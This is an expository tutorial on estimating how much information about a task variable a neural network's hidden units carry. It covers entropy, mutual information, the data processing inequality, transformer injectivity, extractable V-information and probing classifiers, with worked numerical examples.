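# Measuring how much task information hidden units carry, and finding which units carry it

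## Units, task variables and information

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers to turn each input into an answer. In a network that reads handwritten digits accurately, those numbers must somehow reflect which digit the image shows. Researchers want to know how much information about the digit the numbers hold, and which of them hold it. Information theory, which dates from the 1940s, defines the amount of information and measures it in bits. Determining which numbers hold the information is harder, and researchers are still working on it. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) opens with the question of whether some neurons are essential to a network's performance while others play a redundant or secondary role. Part of the difficulty is that "this neuron carries the information" has at least three meanings.

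### A small digit classifier

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the numerals 0 to 9. Each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It computes 20 further numbers from these, then uses those 20 to compute ten outputs, one for each numeral. The highest output is the network's answer.

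The 20 numbers in the middle make up the hidden layer, which is hidden only in the sense that it is neither the input nor the answer. Each of the 20 places in the layer is a unit (other names are neuron and node), and the number that a unit takes for a particular image is its activation. The unit is a fixed part of the network; its activation changes from image to image. The rule for computing it, as Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, write it for networks of any depth, is a weighted sum followed by a fixed curve:

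activation = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the numbers in the layer below, the w's are the unit's weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the activation function. Hintze and Adami's network uses tanh for σ, which squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1. For example, if a unit has two inputs, 1.0 and −1.0, with weights of 0.8 and 0.3 and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the activation is tanh(0.6), about 0.54.

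Training adjusts the weights and biases. Hintze and Adami stopped training when the network recognised 95% of the numerals or had completed a fixed number of passes through the data. The weights then stay fixed, so the same image always produces the same 20 activations. This procedure does not assign numerals to units. The order of the units is also arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their weights does not change the network's answers.

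The task variable is the quantity whose presence in the activations one wants to measure. For the digit classifier, the obvious choice is the label, which has ten possible values and carries much less information than the whole image. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that if the task is to say whether a photograph shows a lion, the image contains at most one bit of relevant information, however many bits it takes to store the pixels. Other possible task variables for the digit classifier include whether the numeral is even and how far the handwriting slants. Information is always measured about a particular variable, so the same 20 activations may hold a lot of information about one variable and little about another.

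The trained network is deterministic, so the probabilities describe the images. Amjad and colleagues run a set of labelled images through the network, record each image's label and the unit's activation, and count how often each combination occurs. Dividing the counts by the number of images gives a table of joint probabilities. Because activations are continuous, they first sort them into a few bins. Their main experiments used only two, "low" and "high", because finer bins made no significant difference for their networks. The examples below also use two-valued activations to keep the arithmetic short.

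### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much an activation reveals about a label, one first needs a measure of how uncertain the label was. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proposed a logarithmic measure; with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, a word he credited to the statistician J. W. Tukey. The entropy of a variable Y is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)),

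where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. A label that never varies has an entropy of zero. A binary label with two equally frequent values has 1 bit, and a digit label with ten equally frequent values has log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. Uneven frequencies lower the figure: a binary label that takes one value 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest reading entropy as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the value. That works as it stands for a fair coin. For a figure like 0.469 one has to imagine asking about many draws at once, since nobody can ask half a question about a single one.

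Now suppose that someone sees the activation T of a unit. For each value of T, some uncertainty about Y remains. The average of what remains, weighted by how often each value of T occurs, is the conditional entropy H(Y|T). Mutual information is the difference:

I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T).

It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the activation. A small case shows how the calculation goes. Let Y be a binary label, half zeros and half ones, and let T be a copy of Y that comes out flipped for 10% of the images, at random. The joint probabilities are:

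| | T = 0 | T = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Y = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The entropy of Y is 1 bit. If T = 0, then Y is 0 with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, so the remaining entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. If T = 1, the two probabilities swap and the remaining entropy is the same. So H(Y|T) is 0.469 bits, and I(Y;T) is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

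T carries only 0.531 bits about Y, even though guessing Y from T succeeds nine times out of ten, because guessing without T already succeeds half the time and someone who relies on T does not know which tenth of the guesses are wrong. McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton (2011), in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, give the general formula for a flipped binary signal, which for a fair label comes to 1 minus the entropy of the flip. The information is zero at a flip rate of 50% and returns to 0.531 bits at 90%, because reversing the unit's value then gives the correct label nine times out of ten. Information also falls steeply at low error rates. For two linked coins that land differently a fifth of the time, an example tabulated by Timme and Lapish, the same formula gives only 0.278 bits.

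Mutual information is symmetric, so a hidden unit's activation is as informative about the label as the label is about the activation. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. A unit with two possible activations can therefore supply at most 1 bit of the 3.32 bits in a digit label, and it takes at least four such units to tell ten numerals apart. Hintze and Adami state that a whole layer can pass on the full label only if the layer's entropy is at least as large as the label's.

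Mutual information leaves out the form of the relationship between two variables. Timme and Lapish give the example of two neurons that share 0.05 bits. We can tell from this value that their activities are related to some extent, but not whether one excites or inhibits the other. Similarly, a hidden unit that is high for even numerals and another that is high for odd ones can carry the same number of bits about parity.

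### More than one unit

The definition extends to several units without any change. Two activations T₁ and T₂ together form a single variable with four values (low-low, low-high and so on), and I(Y;T₁,T₂) is the information in that pair. To ask what T₂ adds for someone who already knows T₁, one needs conditional mutual information:

I(Y;T₂|T₁) = H(Y|T₁) − H(Y|T₁,T₂).

This is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing T₁, minus what remains after seeing both. Adding and subtracting H(Y|T₁) in the definition of I(Y;T₁,T₂) then gives the chain rule:

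I(Y;T₁,T₂) = I(Y;T₁) + I(Y;T₂|T₁).

Let T₁ be the noisy copy from the table, and let T₂ be a second copy of the same label, also flipped 10% of the time, independently of T₁. Both copies are right on 81% of the images and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. When they agree, they match the label with probability 0.81/0.82, about 0.988, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. On the other 18%, one copy is 0 and the other is 1, so the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits, so the two units together carry 1 − 0.258 = 0.742 bits about the label. Of these, 0.531 come from T₁, and the conditional term adds the remaining 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211.

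For a layer of 20 units, the rule has 20 terms, each conditional on all the units before it, and the total is the same for any ordering of the units.

Conditioning on a third variable can raise or lower the information that two variables share, as two of Timme and Lapish's coin examples show. In the first, three coins always land alike. Any two of them share 1 bit, but given the third they share nothing, because the third determines the other two. In the second, two fair coins are independent, and a third shows heads whenever at least one of them does. Given the third coin, the first two share 0.19 bits. The later discussion of redundancy and synergy builds on these effects.

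### Three meanings of "carry"

These quantities give possible meanings to the claim that a particular unit carries the information about the digit.

One meaning is that the unit is informative alone. Its I(Y;T) is above zero, so seeing only its activation reduces uncertainty about the label, on average. Amjad and colleagues computed I(Y;T) for every neuron in their networks. In the table above, I(Y;T) is 0.531 bits.

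Saying that a unit carries information might also mean that the set loses information without it. The loss is the information in all 20 activations minus the information in the other 19. By the chain rule, this equals the conditional mutual information between the label and the unit, given all the others. For the second noisy copy in the set of two, it is 0.211 bits. Hintze and Adami use this kind of comparison when they take units out of a set one at a time and check how much of the information that flows from input to output is lost with each. Removing a unit here means leaving its column out of the table of recorded activations, while the network runs exactly as before.

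The remaining meaning is that the network uses the unit's information to produce its output. One can test this by presenting an image, replacing the unit's activation with another value, letting the rest of the network compute as usual, and checking whether the output changes. Amjad and colleagues did this by setting activations to zero, a form of ablation. Whether a unit counts as used can depend on the replacement value, the images, and how large a change in the output one requires. The result is also harder to interpret when the task variable is not the network's output. If replacing a unit's activation makes the digit classifier misclassify numerals, the unit matters to the answer, but the network may not be using the information the activation carries about the slant of the handwriting.

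Recorded activations are enough to estimate whether a unit is informative alone and whether the set loses information without it. Both estimates can be made from a file with one row per image, a column of labels and 20 columns of activations, even if the network no longer exists. Finding out whether the network uses the unit requires an intervention. The file doesn't record what the output would have been if unit 7 had been high instead of low on the same image, so the experimenter needs the network, or at least the part above the hidden layer.

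### From recorded neurons to artificial ones

The practice of measuring information in neurons is much older than the networks discussed here. As McDonnell and colleagues recount, Norbert Wiener, John von Neumann and Shannon saw in the 1940s that engineering principles such as entropy and feedback might apply to the brain. Engineers and life scientists pursued the idea at the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, but made little progress at the time, mainly because they lacked experimental data.

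A standard experiment developed once recordings of neurons became good enough. *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations* describes it, using the visual cortex as an example. The researcher presents each stimulus many times, because neurons respond a little differently each time, and records the activity of a group of cells. Histograms of the responses give the joint probabilities of stimulus and response, which the researcher uses to calculate the mutual information between them. The stimulus corresponds to the digit label in a classifier.

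Neuroscientists have used such figures to decide which features of a neuron's activity to study. *Applications of Information Theory to Analysis of Neural Data* (Schultz, Ince and Panzeri, 2015) gives a common working definition of a neural code as the smallest set of response variables that contains all, or almost all, of the information in the neuron's firing. One account, dating back to 1928, is that the number of electrical pulses in a stretch of time is enough. To test this, one can compute the information at finer and finer time resolution and see whether it keeps rising. For neurons in the rat thalamus that respond to whisker movements, it kept rising down to a resolution of half a millisecond, the limit of the equipment, so counting their pulses misses information in the timing.

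Neuroscientists usually have recordings from only a few of the cells involved. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) name this as the main limit on their method for finding information spread over several variables, because the method needs the joint state of the whole system. They tested it on small artificial brains for that reason. In an artificial network, by contrast, researchers can record every activation for as many inputs as they choose to run.

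Researchers on artificial networks, though, mostly trained a second, usually simple, classifier to predict some property from the network's activations, rather than tabulating probabilities. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this practice to two 2015 papers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, and to 2016 work on the hidden states of a translation system. Alain and Bengio proposed the same method for image networks in 2016 and called the classifiers "probes". They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and said they were meant to answer the question "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" Probes are now used on large language models too. *LPASS* (2025), a study of software that detects security flaws in code, describes the usual arrangement as one probe after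 each layer, predicting something as simple as the number of lines in a piece of code.

The two traditions are related. Belinkov notes that, in information-theoretic terms, training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. He also observes that early studies largely assumed that a network uses the information a probe finds.

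## Choosing what to measure: total or extractable information

Before estimating how much information a network's activations hold, an experimenter has to choose a task variable, where in the network to record, which units to include, and whether to measure total or extractable information. Total information is everything the activations reveal about the task variable, however hard it is to read out. Extractable information is only what a stated family of readers, such as linear classifiers, can recover. The two can differ widely for the same activations.

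### Task variable, location and units

For the digit classifier, the task variable could be the true label or the network's own answer, which differ on images the network gets wrong. If the network misreads a 4 as a 9, the hidden layer may still contain something that distinguishes this image from real 9s, and a measurement of information about the true label would pick that up. Measuring total information about the network's answer would be pointless here. The network computes its answer only from the 20 hidden activations, so they always determine it, and their total information about it equals the answer's entropy. It is still useful to measure how much of that information a simple reader can extract.

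*How Much is Left?* (2026) makes that kind of measurement for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the language model Qwen3-4B has yet to write while answering a mathematics problem. The error of a linear reader is high in the early layers, falls through the middle third of the network and then levels off at around 80 tokens.

The task variable can also be an intermediate quantity that the network might compute on the way to its answer. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) gives a much-studied example, Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input is only the list of moves so far, but which moves are legal depends on the board, so the state of a particular square is a natural thing to look for in its activations.

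Where activations are measured matters most in transformers, the networks behind current language models, which compute a separate list of activations for every token at every layer. In models that generate text from left to right, the activations at a token depend only on that token and those before it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "love is blind", in which only the context shows that "love" is a noun. A left-to-right model's activations at "love" cannot identify it as a noun, because the context comes later, but its activations at "blind" might. BERT, the model studied in the paper, uses context from both directions, so its activations at either word can identify "love" as a noun.

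Researchers can also easily read too much into where in the computation they take a measurement. Activations recorded before a response appears may still come after the model has selected it, as Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice*, a study of whether language models represent the options they do not choose.

Adding a unit to a set never lowers the set's total information, because by the chain rule the new unit contributes a term that cannot be negative. A set may span several layers. In *How Much is Left?*, a reader given all the layers together made smaller errors than a reader given any one of them.

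### Why depth cannot add total information

Let X be the input, Y the label and T the activations of a layer, which the network computes from X with no other access to Y. The chain rule gives the same total whichever variable comes first:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;T|X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T).

Someone who knows the input can work out the activations, so they add nothing, and I(Y;T|X) is zero. That leaves

I(Y;T) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;X|T) ≤ I(Y;X).

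By the data processing inequality, a layer's activations T cannot hold more total information about the label Y than the input X does. The shortfall, I(Y;X|T), is the information about the label that the input adds once the activations are known. If it is zero, the layer holds exactly as much information about the label as the input does, though a great deal of other information may have been lost, such as the slant of the handwriting.

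The same argument applies from one layer to the next, as long as the later layer receives only the earlier one's activations. It does not apply from one part of a layer to the same part of the next. For example, total information at a single token position can rise with depth because the model brings in information from other positions.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses the inequality as a practical check. The best possible prediction from the full input sets a ceiling on any prediction from the activations. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, a task in which it helps to infer how much the true effects vary between studies. Predictions from the largest model's activations explained 64% of the variance in that hidden quantity on familiar data and only 34% on data of a different kind. Most of this drop came from the data rather than the model's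 representation, because the ceiling also fell, from 76% to 40%. The predictions therefore recovered 84% of what was available in the first case and 85% in the second.

### Do language models lose anything?

Pimentel and colleagues used the inequality to question the practice of looking for linguistic information in a language model. Their argument depends on assuming that BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences, or for two positions in a sentence. They call this assumption mild because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many lists of real numbers, so an exact match would be extraordinarily unlikely. They set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

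Given the assumption, some function BERT⁻¹ turns the activations back into the sentence. Write S for the sentence and Y for a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech. Applying the inequality twice gives

I(Y;S) ≥ I(Y;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Y;S).

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and the activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. The same is true of the activations at a single word, since these also identify the sentence. Measuring this information with a perfect reader would therefore tell us something about the language but nothing about BERT.

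Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real readers are far from perfect. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations identify the word, so they cannot hold less information about its part of speech than the fastText vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data.

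*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the uniqueness assumption for a large class of left-to-right transformers, though not for BERT. It shows that, with probability one, the function from prompts to the final layer's activations at the last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different activations. The proof assumes that the starting weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, that the network's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), and that training consists of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

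The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. For components this smooth, such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. One can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations, so the second case holds. Random starting weights therefore keep the two activations distinct with probability one. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once. A gradient step cannot map a region with volume onto a set without any, so training does not introduce collisions.

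*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that several components of a transformer merge different inputs. It therefore distinguishes invertibility for arbitrary inputs, which these models lack, from invertibility for the inputs they actually receive. The theorem that a transformer loses nothing concerns prompts, which are a sparse, discrete set, so it can hold even though these components merge other inputs. One can still build a model that maps different prompts to the same hidden states, for instance by giving two words exactly the same starting vector.

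The proof treats activations as real numbers, so tests on actual models matter. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, around 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. Storing the weights at 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models after rounding the activations themselves to 8 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the activations match, and it reconstructed all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, exactly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches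 an extension of the theorem to a model's output probabilities.

If this is right, a plot of total information against depth for such a model is a flat line for any task variable defined on the prompt. The theorem also covers the random starting weights, so an untrained network would give the same line as a trained one. We therefore learn almost nothing from measuring total information in a full layer of a language model, though it is still worth measuring where it can vary, as with a few units sorted into "low" and "high".

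### Extractable information

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) instead concluded from the equality argument that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate. A code that assigns each sentence an arbitrary whole number has the same total information about any property as BERT's activations, yet BERT's activations are clearly more useful.

The alternative comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. A reader sees the activations and states a probability for each possible label. If it gives the true label probability q, its loss is log₂(1/q) bits: 0.32 bits for a probability of 0.8, and 1 bit for 0.5. The average loss is the cross-entropy. Let V be the family of readers we allow, and let H_V(Y|T) be the lowest cross-entropy that any of them can achieve. H_V(Y) is the lowest they can achieve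 without seeing the activations. The extractable information is the difference:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Xu and colleagues call this predictive V-information. They require the family to include readers that ignore the activations, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, the result is the ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, it is at most the mutual information and is no longer symmetric, so T may help predict Y much more than Y helps predict T.

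In a simple example, an activation T is uniformly distributed on [0, 4). The label is 0 when T is in [0, 1) or [2, 3), and 1 when T is in [1, 2) or [3, 4). Both labels are equally common and T determines the label, so the total information T carries about the label is 1 bit.

A reader restricted to a single threshold gives one probability for activations below it and another for those above. The best threshold is at 1 (or, by symmetry, at 3). Below 1, which covers a quarter of the cases, the label is always 0, so the loss is zero. Above 1, two thirds of the labels are 1, so the best prediction is a probability of two thirds, with an average loss of 0.918 bits. The overall loss is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the extractable information is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. A threshold at 2 would extract nothing, since both labels are equally common on either side.

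Suppose that the next layer subtracts 2 from every activation of 2 or more. The new activation runs from 0 up to 2, and the label is 0 below 1 and 1 otherwise, so a single threshold now extracts the full bit. The total is still 1 bit, consistent with the data processing inequality, but extractable information has risen from 0.311 bits to 1 because the layer did some of the computation that the reader would otherwise have to do. If the layer instead output the distance of T from 2, it would destroy all the information about the label, and no later layer could recover it. Activations of 0.5 and 3.5, which have different labels, would both become 1.5, and the other activations would be merged in pairs in the same way.

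Othello-GPT shows the same gap between total and extractable information in a trained network. The list of moves determines the board, so activations that identify the moves have complete information about every square. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that linear readers nevertheless reached only about 75% accuracy at telling whether a square was black, white or empty. This is below the 80% that Garg found is possible from knowing who placed each disc, without working out which discs were later flipped. Nonlinear readers reached over 98%. When Nanda and colleagues changed the task variable to whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear readers reached over 99%. The colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Neither fact gives the colour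 by itself, and a linear reader cannot combine them in the way needed because it can only add up contributions.

Researchers sometimes conflate total and extractable information. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), on models for tabular data, uses the performance of logistic regression at each layer to approximate mutual information. But logistic regression is a linear classifier, so its score can rise from one layer to the next merely because the information has become easier to extract linearly. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

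### Which readers to allow

One objection to measuring extractable information is that the result depends on which family of readers the experimenter chooses. In the interval example, one threshold extracts 0.311 bits, two extract at most 0.5, and three extract the full bit, all from the same activation. Two experimenters using different families could reach different but correct answers about which layer of a network is the most informative. Pimentel and colleagues argued against restricting the readers, because the most accurate reader gives the closest estimate of the total. But for a language model we already know the total, at least relative to the prompt.

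Hewitt and colleagues accept the dependence. They treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the information, to be chosen for reasons outside the experiment, and they decline to name a correct one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) give a more definite answer in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They propose matching the family to what the next part of the network can compute, by giving the reader exactly the same form as the component that receives the activations. If that component is a linear output layer, this gives the linear readers that Alain and Bengio used.

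They tried the idea on attention heads, which compare a transformer's tokens and set how much each draws on the others. The task variable was a sentence's syntax tree, which shows how its words depend on one another. They estimated the total at 31.2 bits per English sentence. A reader in the form of an attention head extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, at the seventh layer, while a more restricted reader like those in earlier work extracted only 23. The attention-shaped reader recovered far less from an untrained network, so training affects this measure but not total information.

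Even a family of readers that matches the form of an attention head includes every setting of the head's weights, while a trained head has just one. When Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's own heads as the readers, none produced anything close to a syntax tree, and they leave open whether BERT uses the information. The amount of extractable information also depends on how much of the network the reader represents. In the interval example, a single threshold unit in the next layer can extract only 0.311 bits. But if that layer has three such units, with thresholds at 1, 2 and 3, the layer above can obtain the label exactly by adding the outputs of the units at 1 and 3 and subtracting the output of the unit at 2.

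## Estimating extractable information with probes

To estimate extractable information, an experimenter first chooses a task variable, a set of units and a family of probes. The experimenter then trains a probe from that family to predict the variable from the units' recorded activations, and measures its loss on held-out examples. This procedure is fairly ordinary machine learning, and most of the difficulty lies in interpreting a low loss.

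### From activations to a held-out loss

Probing the digit classifier starts with the file of labels and activations described earlier, which has one row per image. The network's weights stay frozen from here on, so training the probe cannot change the activations.

The stored examples then go into training, validation and test sets. A random split is enough if the examples are unrelated. But if the collection contains the same scan twice, or slightly shifted copies of it, the probe can get the test copy right by memorizing the training copy, and its test loss will be lower than its loss on new images. Related examples therefore have to go into the same set. Word-level data have a milder version of this problem. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to tag "walk" as a verb whatever its role in the sentence. Keeping all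 occurrences of a word in one set prevents this, but the experiment then measures how well the probe handles unfamiliar words, which is a harder task.

The next step is to choose a probe family. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more layers of hidden units between the activations and these sums, which lets it combine activations in more complicated ways. Some researchers also restrict a probe to a few inputs to select units. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower its cross-entropy on the training set, and the validation set is used to make choices such as when to stop training and how large the probe should be.

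In their 2020 study of BERT, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate, with randomly chosen sizes and settings. They selected the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set and used its cross-entropy on the test set as the estimate. Selection has to exclude the test set because the best of 50 probes on any one set outperforms the others partly by luck.

### The cross-entropy bound

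Let q(y|t) be the probability that the probe gives to label y when it sees activations t, and let p(y|t) be the true probability. The probe's expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

E[log₂ 1/q(Y|T)] = H(Y|T) + E[log₂ p(Y|T)/q(Y|T)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits the probe loses because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|T), and

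I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

The trained probe is one member of its family, so its loss cannot be lower than the lowest loss in that family. The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on extractable information as well as on total information.

Suppose a linear probe on the digit classifier's 20 hidden units has a test cross-entropy of 0.72 bits. Ten equally frequent numerals have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the units carry at least 3.32 − 0.72 = 2.60 bits about the numeral, and linear probes can extract at least that much.

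The cross-entropy of 0.72 bits is an average over a finite test set. If the test set has 10,000 images and the loss per image has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the standard error is 1.5/√10,000 = 0.015 bits. The 95% interval is 0.69 to 0.75 bits for the cross-entropy and 2.57 to 2.63 bits for the bound. With 400 test images, the interval for the bound would be 2.45 to 2.75 bits. These intervals cover only the uncertainty about this probe's loss, so a better probe might still raise the bound to 2.9 bits.

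This calculation assumes that the test images are independent. If many come from the same writer, resampling whole writers gives a more realistic interval. Rare, confident mistakes can also distort the average, since a probability of 0.001 for the true label gives a loss of about 10 bits. Mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the probe's output keeps all ten probabilities at 0.001 or above. When the classes are not balanced by design, the label entropy must also be estimated, as Pimentel and colleagues did from tag counts.

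A probe can also give a poor bound because it is overconfident. Suppose a probe guesses a balanced binary label correctly 90% of the time. If it gives each guess a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is 0.469 bits and the bound is 0.531 bits, as for the noisy copy in the earlier table. If it makes the same guesses with a probability of 0.999, the cross-entropy is 0.998 bits and the bound is almost zero. Rescaling the probabilities on the validation set fixes this. A zero or negative bound is not evidence that the information is missing.

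### What accuracy alone can establish

Many studies report only a probe's accuracy. Suppose that there are M equally frequent labels and the probe is wrong on a fraction ε of examples. We can turn its guesses into a crude set of probabilities by always giving the guessed label 1 − ε and dividing the remaining ε evenly among the other M − 1 labels. The cross-entropy of this crude reader is h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1), where h(ε) is the entropy of a binary variable with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. Putting this into the bound gives a form of Fano's inequality:

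I(Y;T) ≥ log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1).

If the digit probe classifies 85% of images correctly, its accuracy gives a bound of 3.322 − 0.610 − 0.475 = 2.237 bits, while its cross-entropy gives 2.60 bits. Accuracy doesn't reflect which images had uncertain predictions, or whether those predictions spread probability over all the numerals or mostly between 4 and 9. Cross-entropy gives the stronger bound as long as the probe's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

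Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, applied Fano's inequality to cases where a language model gives a wrong answer although the right one is in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns a word to KEY1 and another word to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1's word. There are about 50 possible words, and the filler repeats the competing word 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler, the model Qwen2.5-3B ranked the correct word highest among the candidates on 25.5% of trials. By the formula, its choices carry at least 0.45 nats about the correct word. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.)

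Karim and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations. On test trials where the model had answered with a wrong candidate, the probe identified the correct word 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. By the same formula, this accuracy corresponds to 2.32 nats out of a possible 3.91.

Karim and colleagues call the 2.32 nats a proxy rather than a formal bound, because the formula assumes that all the words are equally likely. This holds by design over all trials, but perhaps not over the trials that the model gets wrong. Subtracting 0.45 from 2.32 also does not give the amount of information the model failed to pass on, because 0.45 is only a minimum. For example, a model that swapped words according to a fixed scheme would be wrong every time, yet its answers would determine the correct word. The experiment shows that a linear reader can often recover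 the correct word from activations that led to a wrong answer. It does not show whether the model could have used that information.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. They proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, which keeps the activations but replaces the labels. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, so except by chance it can succeed only on words that occurred in its training set. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy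 on the random ones.

The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and more than 20 points higher on random ones, so its high score on real tags is weaker evidence that the activations encode grammatical information. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity in tagging. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

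Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present.

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise words, but it does not show that the probe did so on the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicts the paper's other tests. One reason to doubt the assumption is that each word's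 random tag is fixed, so any activations that identify the word also determine the tag. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond word-level labels, for instance to properties of whole sentences.

### Comparing activations with a baseline

Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels and change the activations instead. Their control function c takes the activations at a word and returns a vector that depends only on which word it is. They define the gain as the information lost in this step:

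I(Y;T) − I(Y;c(T)) = I(Y;T|c(T)).

The two sides are equal because T determines c(T). The gain is the information the activations give about the label when the word is already known.

In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT's activations had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, which gives a lower bound of 3.38 bits on the information the activations carry about the tags. The probe on fastText's fixed word vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.39 bits, so BERT's estimated gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. Most of the part-of-speech information in BERT's activations is therefore available from the word alone. Context matters more for dependency labels, such as whether a word is the subject or the object, where the English gain was 0.55 bits.

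The true gain cannot be negative, but its estimate can be, as it was for Turkish, because the estimate is the difference between the losses of two imperfect probes. The estimate is too low whenever the activation probe's loss exceeds the lowest loss possible from its input by more than the word-vector probe's loss does.

Subtraction can also hide extractable information that the activations add to the input embedding. Suppose a label has four equally frequent values. A linear reader can tell from the input embedding whether the value is in the first pair or the second, and from the activations which member of the pair it is. Each source yields 1 bit, so the difference is zero, even though the activations supply the bit that the embedding lacks.

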